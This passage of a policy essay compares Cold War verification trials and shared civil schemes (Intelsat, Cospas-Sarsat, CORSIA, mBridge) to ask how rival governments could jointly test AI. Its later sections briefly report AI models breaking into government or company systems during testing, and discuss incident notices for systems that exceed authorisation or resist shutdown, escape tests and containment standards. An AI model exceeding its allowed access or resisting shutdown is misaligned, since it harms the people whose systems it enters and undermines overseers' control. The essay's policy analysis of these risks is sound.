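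Even leaders who want an agreement may be unable to write one that works. The superpowers had signed the threshold treaty in 1974 but still disagreed about how to check compliance. The experiment gave them measurements to settle that dispute, although better relations after 1985 probably made both sides more willing to settle it. The chemical trials exposed faults in the model agreement while negotiators could still change it. Without the trials, inspectors would have found the same faults after 1997, when the rules would have been much harder to amend. In these two cases, the trials probably improved the agreements and perhaps sped them up, but they were not the reason the countries agreed.

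The chemical and biological talks both dealt with private industries that feared for their secrets. Both included practice inspections, and many of the same governments took part. Washington supported the chemical agreement but rejected the biological one. This suggests that trials are not enough when a powerful government opposes the agreement, though the difference between chemistry and biology may also explain part of the outcome. We can't tell from five well-known cases how often trials work, particularly since historians are less likely to write about trials that led nowhere.

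Under the earlier decision rule, a trial can correct a government's estimate of its exposure cost. The rival in the invented example put this cost at 8, which made joining a jointly owned pilot worth 2, compared with 4 for reading the results. If a small trial persuaded it that the true cost was 5, joining would be worth 5 and it would take part. A trial could also show that the cost was higher than the rival had feared, which would give it good reason to stay out. If the rival had refused because it opposed any agreement, a lower cost might not change its decision. Before spending two years on a trial, a host should ask each rival what it would do if the trial went well.

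### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Arms inspectors usually know what they are looking for. An underground explosion has one true yield, which two teams can estimate at the same time with different instruments. An AI model's score, by contrast, depends on the instructions, software and time that evaluators give it, and it may change when they repeat the test. The West German inspectors also had lists of chemicals that negotiators had already agreed on. Governments have no comparable list of forbidden AI capabilities, so a joint AI trial would have to settle part of the definition of those capabilities as well as how to measure them.

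Greco points out that nuclear safeguards account for only three materials, plutonium, thorium and uranium, whose radioactivity helps inspectors find them, while the chemical treaty had to cover a very large number of substances. The chemical trials are therefore a better guide to AI than the nuclear ones, but they still dealt with physical materials, which can't be copied. A company that diverts a tonne of an ingredient will have a tonne missing from its accounts, whereas a developer can copy a model to a hidden server without anything going missing. Inspectors could count chips, but this would measure how much computing a company could do, not how dangerous its models are.

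Ownership also differs, because governments owned the bombs and test sites and could admit foreign scientists by order, whereas private companies own most frontier models. The chemical case suggests that private ownership need not prevent a trial, since Western industry associations supported the projected treaty in principle and met negotiators regularly in Geneva. But the West German company could keep its most valuable secrets out of the inspection, while an AI developer's most valuable secret may be the unreleased model that the evaluators want to test. The developer can reduce the risk by letting evaluators send questions to the model without giving them a copy, although they may then miss faults that deeper access would reveal. Governments also regard frontier AI as more important to national power than they usually considered an ordinary chemical plant, so a company that agrees to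 a trial might still need permission from an unwilling ministry.

The greatest difference from AI may be speed. The first two seismic trials were seven years apart, and the chemical negotiators took nine years to get from a joint draft to a signed treaty. A method used to measure shock waves in 1988 still worked when the threshold treaty took effect in 1990. AI tests go out of date much sooner, as AI agents' rapid progress on coding tasks has shown.

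Arms-control rules can also be very rigid. Smithson reports that inspectors at an early chemical inspection in the United States had brought the wrong electrical adapter. American officials refused to lend them one or let them buy one at a nearby shop, because it would not have been officially approved equipment. An AI trial with a similarly fixed list of software would stop working within months. Before the first model arrives, its partners would need to agree on who may change the test and how quickly the others can check the change.

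## Satellites, aviation and payments: shared schemes and who joined them

Arms-control trials mainly offered governments reassurance about their rivals. Civil technology schemes can offer more tangible benefits, such as a telephone link or the rescue of a crashed pilot. Governments with very different political systems have joined some of these schemes and refused others.

| Scheme | Japan | UAE | Soviet Union or Russia | China |
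|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat (satellite communications) | Joined in 1964 | Joined | Joined in 1991 | Joined in 1977 |
| Intersputnik (its Soviet rival) | Outside | Outside | Founder | Outside |
| Cospas-Sarsat (satellite rescue) | Took part from 1993 | Took part from 2009 | Founder | Took part from 1992 |
| CORSIA pilot phase (aviation emissions) | Volunteered | Volunteered | Outside | Outside |
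| mBridge (digital payments) | Outside | Joined in 2021 | Outside | Joined in 2021 |

### Intelsat and Intersputnik

In August 1964 a group of governments, mostly Western but including Japan, agreed to build a worldwide system of communications satellites, which became Intelsat. Under the agreement, printed in the UK Treaty Series (1966), all states were to have access to the system, and those that wanted to invest could share in owning it. Comsat, a private American corporation, managed the system and held more than half of the ownership and votes. Comsat's partners had little choice, since only the United States and the Soviet Union could then launch such satellites.

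The Soviet Union declined its invitation. Votes depended on how much each country invested in the system and used it, and the CIA's *Intersputnik* (1972) calculated that Moscow would have started with 0.5 percent of the votes, against 61 percent for the United States. Moscow also disliked the plan for a single global system, which it considered hostile to its own Molniya satellites. It objected as well to a seemingly technical rule that admitted only members of the International Telecommunication Union, which kept out East Germany, North Korea, North Vietnam and the People's Republic of China. The imagined host should check whether its own entry conditions would exclude countries in a similar way.

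The 1964 terms were temporary, and the members spent years renegotiating them. The permanent agreement, INTELSAT (1971), opened for signature in August 1971 and took effect in February 1973. Comsat lost its guaranteed role as manager. Each government had one vote in an assembly, which mostly made recommendations. A board made the main decisions, and its members' votes were still weighted by investment and use.

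The new rules limited any member of the board to 40 percent of the votes. An important decision needed either two-thirds of the votes, from at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, however many votes they held. With 40 percent, the United States couldn't pass anything alone. It could usually block a proposal, because the other members had only 60 percent, short of two-thirds, but on a board of 25 it would lose if the other side had 22 governors. Forethought, which models its AI project on Intelsat, would give the United States 52 percent, more than these rules allowed any member.

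By 1972, Intelsat had 83 members, seven working satellites and more than 50 ground stations. Most governments evidently thought the service was worth having on American terms, especially as they could expect better terms later.

The Soviet Union presented its proposed rival, Intersputnik, at a United Nations conference in Vienna in August 1968. Its main attraction was that every member would have one vote. Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, one of the sponsors, that month. Nine communist countries signed the agreement in November 1971, and it took effect in July 1972, according to the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*.

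The CIA expected the equality among Intersputnik's members to be "more apparent than real", because the organization was based in Moscow and only the Soviet Union could build and launch the satellites. As a rival's intelligence agency, the CIA had reason to be critical, but its point about the satellites is hard to dispute. It also applies to WAICO, whose members could have equal votes and still depend on China for computing power and training.

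Meanwhile, Moscow was arranging to use Intelsat without joining it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to move their emergency hotline to satellites, with a Soviet ground station for Intelsat and an American one for Molniya. According to the CIA, the agreement spared Moscow from dealing formally with Intelsat. Soviet officials also asked about using their Intelsat station's spare capacity commercially. In the decision rule, u was high because an outsider could get much of what it needed.

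The Soviet Union joined Intelsat only in 1991, long after the 1973 reform reduced American voting power. The small vote it would have had was therefore probably not the only thing keeping it out. China accepted the same voting rules when it joined in 1977, at a time when it had no communications satellites of its own. A government that has a working alternative, as the Soviet Union did, can hold out for more influence than one that doesn't.

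### A rescue system built by both superpowers

By the mid-1970s, American aircraft carried radio beacons that switched on in a crash, but search planes had trouble finding the signal. The United States, Canada and France began work on a satellite system, Sarsat, that could locate a beacon from how its frequency seemed to change as the satellite passed overhead. The Soviet Union was planning its own system, Cospas, to find ships in distress.

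Levesque (2010) wrote *Cospas-Sarsat 1979-2009* as head of the joint programme's secretariat. Agencies from the four countries agreed in Leningrad in November 1979 to make the two systems work together, and they ratified the agreement the following year despite the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Levesque thinks the project suited East-West cooperation because it was humanitarian and involved no exchange of money or technology.

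The partners agreed on which signals the equipment had to receive and how well it had to perform, then each built its own. Microwaves & RF's *Cold-War Cooperation Birthed Search And Rescue System* (2011) quotes an American mission manager explaining in 1984 that "they can receive our signals and we can receive theirs, period." Moscow did not want to improve American military communications, so the Soviet satellites did not pick up a distress frequency that the American military used, but the partners accepted this and shared the other frequencies.

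AI institutes could likewise agree on a format for incident reports or test scores while keeping their software private. But the rescue partners could easily check one another's work by comparing the satellite's location for a crashed plane with where the plane was found, and AI institutes have no such check when their scores differ.

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite on 30 June 1982. On 10 September, a few days after its relay began working, a Canadian ground station used it to detect a crash in British Columbia, and rescuers found three survivors. Levesque says this was enough to convince doubters. By the middle of 1984 the system had helped save more than 255 people in over 90 incidents. For a time that year it relied entirely on Soviet satellites, because the American one had failed.

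The early rescues depended on a compromise over equipment. The partners wanted to introduce a better digital beacon, but they also made the satellites able to detect the old beacons, since aircraft already carried more than 250,000 of them. The first rescue with a new beacon came only in December 1984. If the partners had tested only the new technology, they would have had almost nothing to show politicians for two years. The imagined host could similarly accept the incident reports that companies already write for other regulators while it develops a better form.

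The partners declared the system operational in July 1985 and then spent three years negotiating a treaty, which they signed on 1 July 1988. They needed a permanent secretariat and secure funding, and the International Maritime Organization would not include the system in its safety rules until the governments providing it had formally promised to keep it running and free to use.

The four parties to the Cospas-Sarsat agreement are the United States, Canada, France and Russia, which took the Soviet Union's place in 1992. Each must supply at least one basic part of the space system at its own expense. At the start, the Soviet Union supplied two satellites with all their equipment. The United States also supplied two satellites, and France and Canada supplied the instruments for the American ones. The four share administrative costs equally and make decisions unanimously, so Canada has as much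 formal power as the United States.

Other countries can take a lighter role, either by running ground stations that receive the signals or by using the alerts and keeping a register of their beacons. ICAO's *The International COSPAS-SARSAT Programme Agreement*, a list kept by the UN's aviation agency, shows 30 countries in the first group and nine in the second. China joined as a user in 1992 and moved to the ground station group in 1997. Japan and the UAE also run ground stations. Any state may become a full party if it supplies part of the space system and the existing parties agree to the arrangement, but the list still shows only the original four. India has provided satellite equipment since the 1990s but is not a full party.

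China, Japan and the UAE therefore accepted a system in which four other governments write the main rules. They had little reason to refuse, because the drawbacks of joining were small enough for a small practical advantage to outweigh them. Suppose a country values the alerts at 10 and can get 90 percent of that value with its own ground station, but only 70 percent by relying on its neighbours. If the drawbacks in exposure and status are 0.5 each, joining is worth 9 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 8 even if it brings no influence, compared with 7 for staying out.

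The French space agency's *Cospas-Sarsat* page now credits the system with saving more than 60,000 people. It is an unusually favourable case, though, because rescuing a Soviet sailor did not disadvantage the United States, whereas a safer Chinese AI model might also sell better.

### CORSIA's voluntary years

In 2016, ICAO, a UN agency, agreed to create CORSIA, a scheme to offset some of the carbon dioxide from international flights. Because ICAO runs the scheme, governments can join without following a rival's lead. ICAO planned two voluntary phases, a pilot from 2021 to 2023 and a first phase from 2024 to 2026. From 2027 to 2035, the scheme covers countries that had more than a certain share of air traffic in 2018, except for some poorer and smaller states. Any other country can volunteer.

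Airlines have to buy carbon credits when total emissions from covered flights exceed a baseline. Suppose these flights emit 500 million tonnes in a year and the baseline is 400 million. One-fifth of the total is above the baseline, so each airline must offset one-fifth of its own emissions on those flights. An airline that emitted 2 million tonnes would need 400,000 credits of one tonne each.

The carbon-credit scheme covers a flight only if the countries at both ends take part, as the Financial Express' *India's airlines face new carbon-credit rules in 2027* explains. An airline that has to pay on a route therefore doesn't compete there with one that is exempt because its government stayed out. The rule also means that each new member adds more possible routes than the last. Going from 88 countries to 134 raises membership by about half but more than doubles the number of possible country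 pairs, from 3,828 to 8,911, although many of these pairs have no direct flights.

ICAO's *CORSIA States for Chapter 3 State Pairs* (2020) lists the 88 countries that volunteered for 2021, including Japan, the UAE and the United States. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, then the five members of BRICS, all stayed out. India wanted its airlines to have more time to grow before they faced the cost.

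China's reasons are less clear. An EnviroNews Nigeria article about China's decision to skip the pilot phase cites a source who said China wanted its own environmental projects to be eligible for credits. ICAO approved a Chinese credit programme in March 2020, but China still did not volunteer. It may have wanted more than this, or objected to accepting a duty that would become expensive later.

Airlines did not have to buy any carbon credits during the pilot phase, which began in 2021, because the pandemic kept emissions below the 2019 baseline, according to Offset8 Capital's *CORSIA in 2025*. Governments could practise collecting emissions data, but the pilot never tested whether airlines would pay for credits or whether governments would make them. A pilot of AI testing would also leave compliance and enforcement untested if no model failed during its two years.

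The number of volunteers still grew to 130 by 2026, according to ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter June 2026* (2026). Practical help probably contributed. ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter July 2026* (2026) reports that 16 countries train others in the scheme's procedures and 125 have asked for such help. Japan, for instance, trained Cambodia in 2026. Governments reported 99 percent of the world's 2024 emissions from international aviation through ICAO's registry. That would hardly have been possible without data from China, so China seems to have accepted the scheme's reporting part years before it accepted the duty to offset.

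### What the compulsory phase has met with

From 2027 the scheme will cover 134 countries, only four more than in 2026, but India and China will now take part. China's aviation authority has confirmed that it will participate from 2027 to 2029, according to 中财网's *中国民航2027年入CORSIA 推动SAF与碳信用双爆发* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The report describes this participation as independent and orderly, which makes a compulsory phase sound like China's own choice. China has announced a commitment for only three of the phase's nine years and requires its airlines to use offsets that the Chinese government recognises. Waiting six years seems to have done China little harm, and it is joining partly on its own terms.

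Airlines may not find enough credits to buy. IATA, the airlines' trade association, estimated they would need about 200 million for 2024 to 2026, but only about 43 million were available, according to CAPA's *IATA reports offsetting demand of up to 214m tonnes of CO2* (2026). A Bloomberg columnist in the Taipei Times (2026) suggests that airlines were also slow to buy because they expected the United States or the European Union to change course. Donald Trump has neither endorsed the scheme nor publicly criticised it. If the United States left, demand for credits in the compulsory phase would fall by an estimated 15 percent.

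The European Union thinks CORSIA requires too little, which shows that a scheme designed to keep reluctant members can lose the support of members that want stricter rules. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed that, from 2029, the EU's own carbon market should also cover flights leaving Europe for airports within 5,000 kilometres of Frankfurt. ICAO warned that airlines might pay twice for the same emissions. Mondaq's *EU ETS Reforms*, a legal analysis, says that they would not, although European operators' costs would be higher than under CORSIA alone.

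Compulsory participation is also less binding than it sounds, because ICAO leaves enforcement to each country. The Taipei Times column calls the present enforcement patchy and the environmental benefits negligible, but considers the scheme better than nothing. IATA is more enthusiastic. Orient Aviation's *IATA marks the 10th anniversary of CORSIA* (2026) reports that IATA expects the scheme to cover about 85 percent of global emissions from 2027, presumably meaning those from international flights. Both views could be right, since a scheme can cover most flights and still require little of airlines.

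### mBridge and the departure of its neutral partner

The payments platform mBridge grew out of a trial between the central bank of Thailand and its counterpart in Hong Kong, which has its own currency. In 2019 they began testing whether banks in the two places could pay each other directly in digital money issued by central banks. The UAE's central bank and a research institute of China's central bank joined in February 2021. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks and based in Switzerland, helped run the project through its Hong Kong office.

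When a Thai company pays an Emirati supplier, the money usually passes through several banks, is often converted into dollars on the way, and may take days to arrive. On mBridge, a Thai bank can exchange digital baht for digital dirhams with a bank in the UAE on a ledger that the central banks share. Both halves of the exchange happen together, so neither bank can take the other's money without paying. In a six-week pilot in 2022, 20 commercial banks made more than 160 payments and currency exchanges, worth over $22 million.

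Saudi Arabia joined in 2024. By then there were also more than 25 observers, including the European Central Bank and a branch of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Neither Japan nor Russia was a member. That year Japan joined Agorá, a different BIS project, with central banks from the United States, Britain, France, Switzerland, South Korea and Mexico. As with WAICO and Pax Silica, governments formed two groups working on similar problems, though here the BIS had helped to organise both.

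On 31 October 2024 Agustín Carstens, the head of the BIS, announced that the BIS was leaving mBridge. He said that the project was mature enough for its members to run and denied that politics was the reason. But Russia had hosted a BRICS summit the week before, where it promoted ways to trade without the dollar. Carstens also said that mBridge had not been built for BRICS and that the BIS could not work with countries under sanctions. The timing makes it plausible that politics played some part.

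The members kept the platform going. According to China's central bank, it had handled payments worth about 387 billion yuan (roughly $55 billion) by the end of November 2025, about 95 percent of it in digital yuan. The central banks run the platform jointly, but a scheme that carries mostly one member's currency will probably come to depend on that member. The members of an AI pilot with a neutral secretariat should therefore agree at the start who takes over if the secretariat leaves.

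The UAE's choice is also evidence about the third-country cost, T, that may keep it out of an AI pilot with China. The UAE joined mBridge even though it could weaken American sanctions, which work partly because so many payments pass through dollars and American banks. The United States still agreed to the AI campus in Abu Dhabi in 2025. The United States may tolerate its partners' work with China on payments more readily than work on frontier models, so the host can't assume T is the same for every subject.

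### Benefits, influence, exposure and access from outside

The next table compares what each scheme offered its members and what governments could get without joining. CORSIA's entry describes the pilot phase.

| Scheme | Immediate benefit | Influence | Exposure | What outsiders could get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | Telephone and television links | Votes by investment and use | Low | Access to the satellites by arrangement |
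| Intersputnik | Free test channels, few ground stations | Equal votes, Soviet satellites | Low for the Soviet Union, dependence for others | Little at first |
| Cospas-Sarsat | Rescues from the first months | Four equal parties, little say for others | Very low | Free distress alerts |
| CORSIA | Training, but no income or service | Through ICAO, with many other states | Emissions data and a possible future cost | Exemption for their routes |
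| mBridge | Faster payments | Joint control by central banks | Payment data and possible American displeasure | Reports, or a place as an observer |

Immediate benefits seem to matter a great deal to governments that can't produce them alone. They help explain why China accepted American voting power in Intelsat and why the UAE uses a rescue system in which it has no vote. They matter less to a government that already has its own version of the service. Japan's banks could make international payments through existing dollar networks, so mBridge offered Japan less than it offered China, which wants to depend less on those networks.

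Equal votes didn't reliably attract members either. Intersputnik offered them and remained small, while Intelsat, whose voting rules favoured the largest investors, grew to 109 members by 1983. Influence mattered most to the Soviet Union, which was able to refuse to join. The imagined host should expect the same of China, which has its own developers and testing institutes, but the UAE may care more about what it receives than about influence.

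Japan, the UAE, Russia and China all accepted the UN and UNESCO schemes on AI, which have neutral hosts and make light demands. CORSIA also has a neutral host but makes heavier demands, so it helps to show which of the two features mattered. Japan and the UAE volunteered for its pilot phase, while Russia and China did not. A neutral host is therefore not enough to bring in every major state when a scheme could impose costs on its companies. China appeared willing to report emissions but not to offset them, which suggests that the demands mattered more than the host, at least for China.

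Free access discourages countries from joining a scheme only when the burden of joining outweighs the extra benefit. The Soviet Union could stay out of Intelsat partly because it could use the satellites anyway, and countries outside CORSIA avoided its costs. Yet Cospas-Sarsat gives its alerts to everyone and has attracted dozens of participants. The host can therefore publish its safety findings freely as long as it keeps the burden of taking part very low.

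None of the four main schemes required a government to reveal anything as sensitive as an unreleased frontier model, so they are better evidence about benefits and votes than about the risk of exposing secrets. The rescue partners, for example, designed their system so that they wouldn't need to trust one another with secrets.

The Soviet Union had its own satellites in both fields, so having an alternative can't fully explain why it refused Intelsat but helped found Cospas-Sarsat. The schemes also differed in what a partner added, since an American telephone satellite did nothing to improve Molniya but an American rescue satellite could find a Soviet ship sooner. If one satellite passes over a sinking ship every four hours, four evenly spaced satellites reduce the longest wait to one hour, whoever owns them. The imagined host's register could work the same way, because a Chinese report of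 a faulty AI system might warn a Russian power company using the same system before it fails there too.

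## What governments from rival blocs could test together

During the Cold War, the satellite rescue partners agreed on signals and kept their equipment private. Rivals in AI need similar subjects, where the information each government reveals helps safety more than it helps the other side's developers or spies. Three plausible candidates for the imagined host are notice of serious incidents, methods for testing models before release, and a joint test of an actual model. The United States and China have begun discussing the first two, though so far they have mostly agreed to keep talking.

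### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the talks left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal. When Trump and Xi met at the White House four days later, Xi urged AI safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

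Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. But late on 25 September the White House released a fact sheet announcing a channel for communicating about incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, due to meet by November. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel.

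The two governments gave the dialogue different names. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and claimed that both leaders had agreed to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Their accounts of the expected agenda also differed, which matters more. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent expected to discuss checks on advanced models before release and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary listed neither.

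Bessent went further in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences. A few days later, VOA relayed a Reuters report that the incident channel was not yet working and that communication still depended largely on direct contact between senior officials. That may be enough when both officials are available and on good terms, but it's a poor way to report an urgent incident, such as a model breaking into computers overnight.

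### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. This account is broader than Bessent's and does not mention military decisions.

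Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's account but commit China to much less. On 28 November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Even Bessent's version leaves a lot open. An officer with ten seconds to approve a target chosen by an AI system is involved in the decision but may have no time to disagree. The imagined host should leave this subject out of its pilot because checking compliance would require inspecting military command systems.

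Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). When a reporter in Shenzhen asked what minimal safeguards would involve, Trump said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

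Putin joined the two leaders for an hour and a half that day. Their joint declaration reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, as Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. Putin told reporters that everyone had broadly agreed to pay attention to some uses of AI to prevent security threats. The Russian news agency Prime's headline claimed that the three leaders had reached an agreement on the safe use of AI, which goes further than what Putin said. According to Prime, he said a week later that international cooperation on using AI, including in social services, was a focus of the wider summit. The three governments have therefore discussed AI risks together, but there is no sign that they agreed on anything to test.

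### Three subjects compared

| | Incident notices | Testing methods | Joint model test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What governments exchange | Time, effects, networks reached, urgent advice | Procedures, scoring rules, practice tasks | Scores and logs for public models |
| What stays at home | The model, its code, unrepaired flaws | Secret tasks, results for unreleased models | Unreleased models, national test sets |
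| A useful result | The other side limits the damage and doesn't retaliate | An institute finds a fault in its own test | Both sides confirm or rule out the same dangerous behaviour |
| Likely abuse | A false notice to hide an attack | Training models to pass | Quoting results against a competitor |

#### Notice of serious incidents

In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. Australia is an American ally, but if the model had entered a Chinese ministry's network, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from American computers and might have taken it for an attack. Christopher LaRoche warned of this kind of mistake in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. According to EconoTimes's summary of his argument, the United States and China lack both shared criteria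 for when an incident deserves a notice and a common understanding of how to respond to one.

The imagined host could propose that a government notify the other side only if an AI system run by one of its developers had exceeded what its operators authorised and had either entered a network in another country or resisted being shut down. Within six hours, the government would report when the incident happened, which networks the system had reached, whether it had stopped and what to block. It could explain the cause two weeks later. Governments could leave less serious incidents for the register.

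The government whose developer runs the system should report first, because a victim that raises the alarm shows the other side which intrusions it can detect. The reporting government may lose little, since some developers publish such incidents anyway. Anthropic, for example, disclosed in July that its Claude model had breached three companies' systems during testing, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. The government might still stay silent for fear of claims for damages, so the partners should agree that reporting an incident is not an admission of liability.

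The receiving government also has to believe the notice. Suppose American officials find an intruder from Chinese servers and put the chance that it was an accident rather than a deliberate attack at 10 percent. They expect Beijing to send a notice after 80 percent of accidents, and a false notice to disguise 20 percent of deliberate attacks. Once a notice arrives, the chance of an accident rises to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31 percent, so an attack still looks more likely. If each notice had to include logs that are hard to fake, and Beijing could therefore disguise only 5 percent of attacks, the chance would rise to 64 percent. These numbers are invented to illustrate why a telephone line alone may not reassure the receiving government.

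Serious incidents may be too rare to test the channel within a year, so the partners would need drills. They could hold six, two of them without warning, and measure how long it takes to reach an official who can order a network disconnected. If it usually takes eleven hours, the partners will have found a delay worth fixing, without either government revealing anything about a real model.

#### Methods for testing models

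Governments should start by exchanging methods for containment, which means keeping a model under test away from outside networks. Sharing these methods helps prevent accidents and reveals little about what a country's models can do. Containment is also where many scientists most want common rules. Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) describes an October letter in which about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents.

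The institutes could then exchange scoring rules and practice tasks. For example, the Chinese institute might explain how it decides whether a model has tried to escape a simulated network, and the host might find that its own software doesn't detect failed attempts. The host could then improve its test without China revealing anything about its unreleased models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, also thinks cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, although he warns that distrust could hinder this.

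Each institute should keep tasks that would help an attacker within its own country. The institutes also need to protect ordinary tasks from developers who would train models on them. One way is to share half the tasks and keep the other half secret, using the same structure and difficulty in both halves but different details. If a model solves 80 percent of the shared tasks and only 40 percent of the secret ones, its developer has probably trained it on the shared ones.

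Either side could also share only old methods while collecting the other's best ones. The partners can limit this by exchanging one method at a time, on the same day and on the same subject. A larger weakness, which they can't remove, is that the exchange shows how a government says it tests models, but not whether it tests them that way or acts on the results.

#### A joint test of an actual model

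Testing the same model would show whether the shared methods work. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured the same explosions with their own instruments, and the AI safety institutes have already tested the same models. Rivals could do this with two models that anyone can download, one American and one Chinese. Each side's institute would run both models at home and give the other its scores and logs.

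The test has to be large enough to distinguish a real disagreement from chance. Suppose a model succeeds on 60 percent of tasks, and each institute gives it a different random sample of 100. Chance alone would put the two institutes' scores at least 7 percentage points apart about a third of the time. With 1,000 tasks each, the equivalent gap would be about 2 points. A small trial could therefore cause a dispute over a difference produced by chance, particularly if the Chinese institute gave the American model the lower score.

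Politicians could also misuse correct results. According to AsiaOne, Bessent has spoken of "dangerous" Chinese AI models that attackers use, and has argued that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead. If a joint test found a serious fault in the Chinese model, American officials could cite the finding to discourage other countries from buying Chinese AI, and Chinese officials could do the same with the American model. The partners should agree in advance to publish the results for both models together and let each institute add its objections.

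The institutes should also keep some findings private. If they discover an easy way to remove a public model's safeguards, publishing the method would help criminals, and the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The institutes could announce that the weakness exists and give the details only to the developer.

The first trial should exclude unreleased models. Each institute could test its own developers' models and tell the other only whether they passed, but the other could not check the result. A government would be most tempted to lie when a model it considered strategically important failed.

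### Two declarations that the United States and China did not sign

In the same months, other governments signed two texts that cover much of what the imagined host wants to test. Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched the first, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on 21 September. Leaders from 21 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, and from the European Commission had signed by the next day. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) also lists the UAE, Kenya, Kazakhstan and South Africa. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

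The signatories want developers to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to consider a new institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI reaches agreed capability levels. But they do not define those levels, and their call does not create a joint test or a reporting system.

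Nine governments signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. These counts come from the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026); BetaKit reported six governments and ten companies.

The Paris signatories went further on evaluation by committing to a common framework for frontier models and agreeing to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They also plan a public repository that could hold test protocols and results, and they expect the network of AI safety institutes to help make those results comparable. If they build the repository, Chinese and Russian engineers could read it without their governments joining any agreement.

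The signatories' commitments on incidents are weaker. They see value in classifying incidents consistently and sharing timely information about serious ones, but they agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". The hypothetical host could offer its register as a trial of a cooperation mechanism, at least among the nine governments.

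### The case against sharing with a rival

Trump has long argued that regulating AI would hold back American companies and help China win the race. In September, he agreed to the alert system but was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Someone who shares his view could see even a small joint trial as the start of a global regulator that would slow American developers while Chinese ones ignored it.

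This is a good reason to refuse a common regulator, but notices and shared methods don't require one. A notice doesn't let Beijing stop an American release, and each government can decide for itself what to do with the other's testing advice. Trump announced the joint guardrails less than two months after resisting new ones, so he may have accepted some of this reasoning, though he may also have wanted something to announce.

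The fear of leaks is harder to answer. Even if the partners exclude the most sensitive subjects, engineers who meet regularly will learn something about what the other side can do. A government that thinks it is far ahead may reasonably decide that even this is too much to reveal.

Either side could also use the talks to buy time. Beijing might hope that Washington would hold back new chip restrictions while the talks continued. But the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. Washington, in turn, might cite the talks as a reason not to regulate developers at home. The imagined host could guard against delay by setting deadlines, such as closing the incident trial if the partners have not held a drill within 90 days.

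Other critics think such exchanges do too little. The October letter says that voluntary commitments by companies are not enough and calls for independent oversight. The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, thinks the EU's AI Act can already deal with AI systems that escape control. A government that agrees with either view can still exchange notices with a rival, as long as it doesn't use the exchange as an excuse to drop stricter rules at home.

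### Who a two-power channel leaves out

None of the three arrangements includes more than two of the five governments below. The entries for the call show the signatures reported in September, and leaders could still sign later.

| Government | Call for Control | Paris Declaration | US–China channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | No | Yes | No |
| UAE | Yes | No | No |
| Russia | Not among the reported signatories | No | No |
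| China | No | No | Yes |
| United States | No | No | Yes |

The channel would still help the other three a little if a warning led a developer to shut down a faulty model that they also use. But neither the United States nor China has publicly promised to pass on what it learns. As a US ally, Japan would probably get some warnings from the United States, but it would have no right to them. China might also send fewer warnings if it expected the United States to share them with its allies.

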